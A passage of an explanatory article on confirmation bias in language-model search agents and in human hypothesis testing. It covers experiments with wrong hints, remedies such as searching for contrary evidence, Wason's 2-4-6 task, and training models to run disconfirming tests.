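Xiao and Yu also tried two instructions as remedies on six models that had received the wrong hint. The first was to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis, and the second was to open at least one source for each candidate the agent had seen. The table shows how each instruction changed the percentage of runs in which the agent opened a document for the correct author, and the percentage of correct answers.

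| Model | Search against: opened | Search against: correct | Read both: opened | Read both: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

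Instructing Sol to search for evidence against the hypothesis undid nearly all the damage. GLM-5 also improved greatly, although it opened barely more documents than before, so the instruction must have changed how it used them. MiniMax opened more contrary documents but became less accurate, so a developer who tracked only the number of contrary documents opened would have wrongly concluded that the instruction helped.

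People have a similar problem with search terms, but reminders seem to help them less. Across 21 studies, *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) found that prior beliefs shape people's search terms, and that the narrow results then limit how much they change their minds. Prompting people to correct for this had limited success. When Leung and Urminsky made a search engine and a chatbot return broader results, people updated their beliefs more, which suggests that much of their apparent stubbornness came from the narrow results they had read.

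### When the answer is hard to find

A hint can change an agent's answer without narrowing its search. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave two open models 100 difficult questions and a library of about 100,000 documents. The hint was usually a wrong answer that the model had given without searching, which they presented to it as its own tentative guess. The hint raised the share of answers repeating that guess from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. But neither model became worse at finding documents that contained the correct answer, and adding the hint changed which documents they retrieved about as much as repeating a run without it did.

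The search engine in this study matched documents by meaning, so a name in the query probably affected the results less than in Xiao and Yu's keyword search. None of the 21 Nemotron runs that repeated the guess had found a document with the answer. The model may have repeated its guess because it had found no better answer.

Agents also often failed to open useful search results. In a smaller experiment, Pagadala and colleagues put a document containing the answer at the top of the first results, but the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Pasting the decisive passages into the prompt raised accuracy over an unaided search by 57 points for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron. An agent that ignores a contrary page may be bad at opening useful pages of any kind, so a test of bias should also count the agreeing pages it ignores.

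Agents usually get hard search questions wrong when they fail to find the key evidence. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) looked at 366 questions on which some agents had retrieved the key evidence and others hadn't. Agents that had retrieved it answered 73.8% correctly, compared with 2.2% for those that hadn't. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that more than half of agents' queries came from their own hypotheses rather than from leads in earlier results. It concludes that agents mainly look for support for what they already suspect. But searching for a suspected answer can also be a good way to find out that it is wrong.

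### Tests that can prove a guess wrong

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects the rule is "increasing by 2" will typically try triples that fit that guess, such as 6, 8, 10. The answer will be "yes" every time, because the actual rule is any increasing sequence. Only a triple that doesn't fit their guess, such as 2, 4, 7, can show them that the guess is too narrow.

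In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) use the term "positive test strategy" for people's habit of testing cases they expect to fit the rule. They argue that the strategy fails in Wason's task because he chose a rule broader than the obvious guess. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", the guess "increasing by 2" would have been too broad, and only a positive test such as 1, 3, 5 could have refuted it.

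Positive tests are often the better choice. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all cases have some property, and a hypothesis picks out the same fraction but gets some cases wrong. It then wrongly includes as many cases as it wrongly leaves out. The wrongly included cases are spread over a fraction $p$ of the total and the others over $1-p$, so

$$\frac{P(\text{refutation}\mid\text{positive test})}{P(\text{refutation}\mid\text{negative test})}=\frac{1-p}{p}$$

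A test's value depends on whether it could prove the hypothesis wrong. A positive test, which checks a case where the hypothesis predicts a yes, can often do so. If one star in ten has planets, checking a star predicted to have them is nine times as likely to expose an error as checking one predicted to have none.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, ran a version of Wason's task on six language models that reason before answering and five that don't, counting three Qwen3 models in both groups. Each game began with a triple that fit four rules, including the hidden one. For 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether it fit the hidden rule. A program then checked whether each triple fit the model's guess. Only 12% to 42% of the models' tests contradicted their current guess.

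Models that ran more tests that contradicted their guess tended to find the rule more often. But when Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% even though the share of tests that contradicted its guess fell from 33% to 12%. Avoiding such tests therefore can't be the main reason that model fails to find the rule.

Jhaveri and colleagues cite Klayman and Ha's objection and reply that the hidden rules they use are generally broad, but some are narrow. "At least one odd number" fits seven in eight triples, while "all end with 1" fits only one in a thousand. If the rule is "all end with 1" and a model that starts from −1, −21, −81 guesses "descending", a positive test such as 9, 5, 2 would show the model that its guess was wrong, yet the score counts that test as a sign of confirmation bias.

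They also tried two instructions that psychologists developed for people. "Think in opposites" tells the model to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. "Dual goal" tells it to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for all others, called MED. The table gives the average percentage of games in which models found the rule.

| Models | No added instruction | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
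|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Both instructions clearly helped the models that reasoned. These models also ran more negative tests, meaning tests that contradicted their guesses, but the extra negative tests may not have caused the improvement. When Tweney and colleagues introduced the DAX and MED labels in 1980, people became much better at finding the rule while running even fewer negative tests than usual. Klayman and Ha explain that people treated the two labels as separate hypotheses and ran positive tests of each.

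Training can teach models some of this behaviour. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the tests it had proposed under the "think in opposites" instruction. After training, the model found more rules than before without being given the instruction, and it also got better at correcting its mistakes in mathematics. It solved 60% of a set of competition problems within five retries, compared with 33% before training. The 32-billion-parameter model's gains in mathematics were not statistically significant.

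Searching for a suspected answer is also a positive test, and whether it can expose a wrong answer depends on the documents being searched. In Xiao and Yu's document collection, searching for the wrong author's name mostly returned documents that credited that author, so the search was almost as unlikely to reveal the mistake as testing 6, 8, 10 in Wason's 2-4-6 task. On the open web, a search for a popular misconception will often find a page that debunks it.
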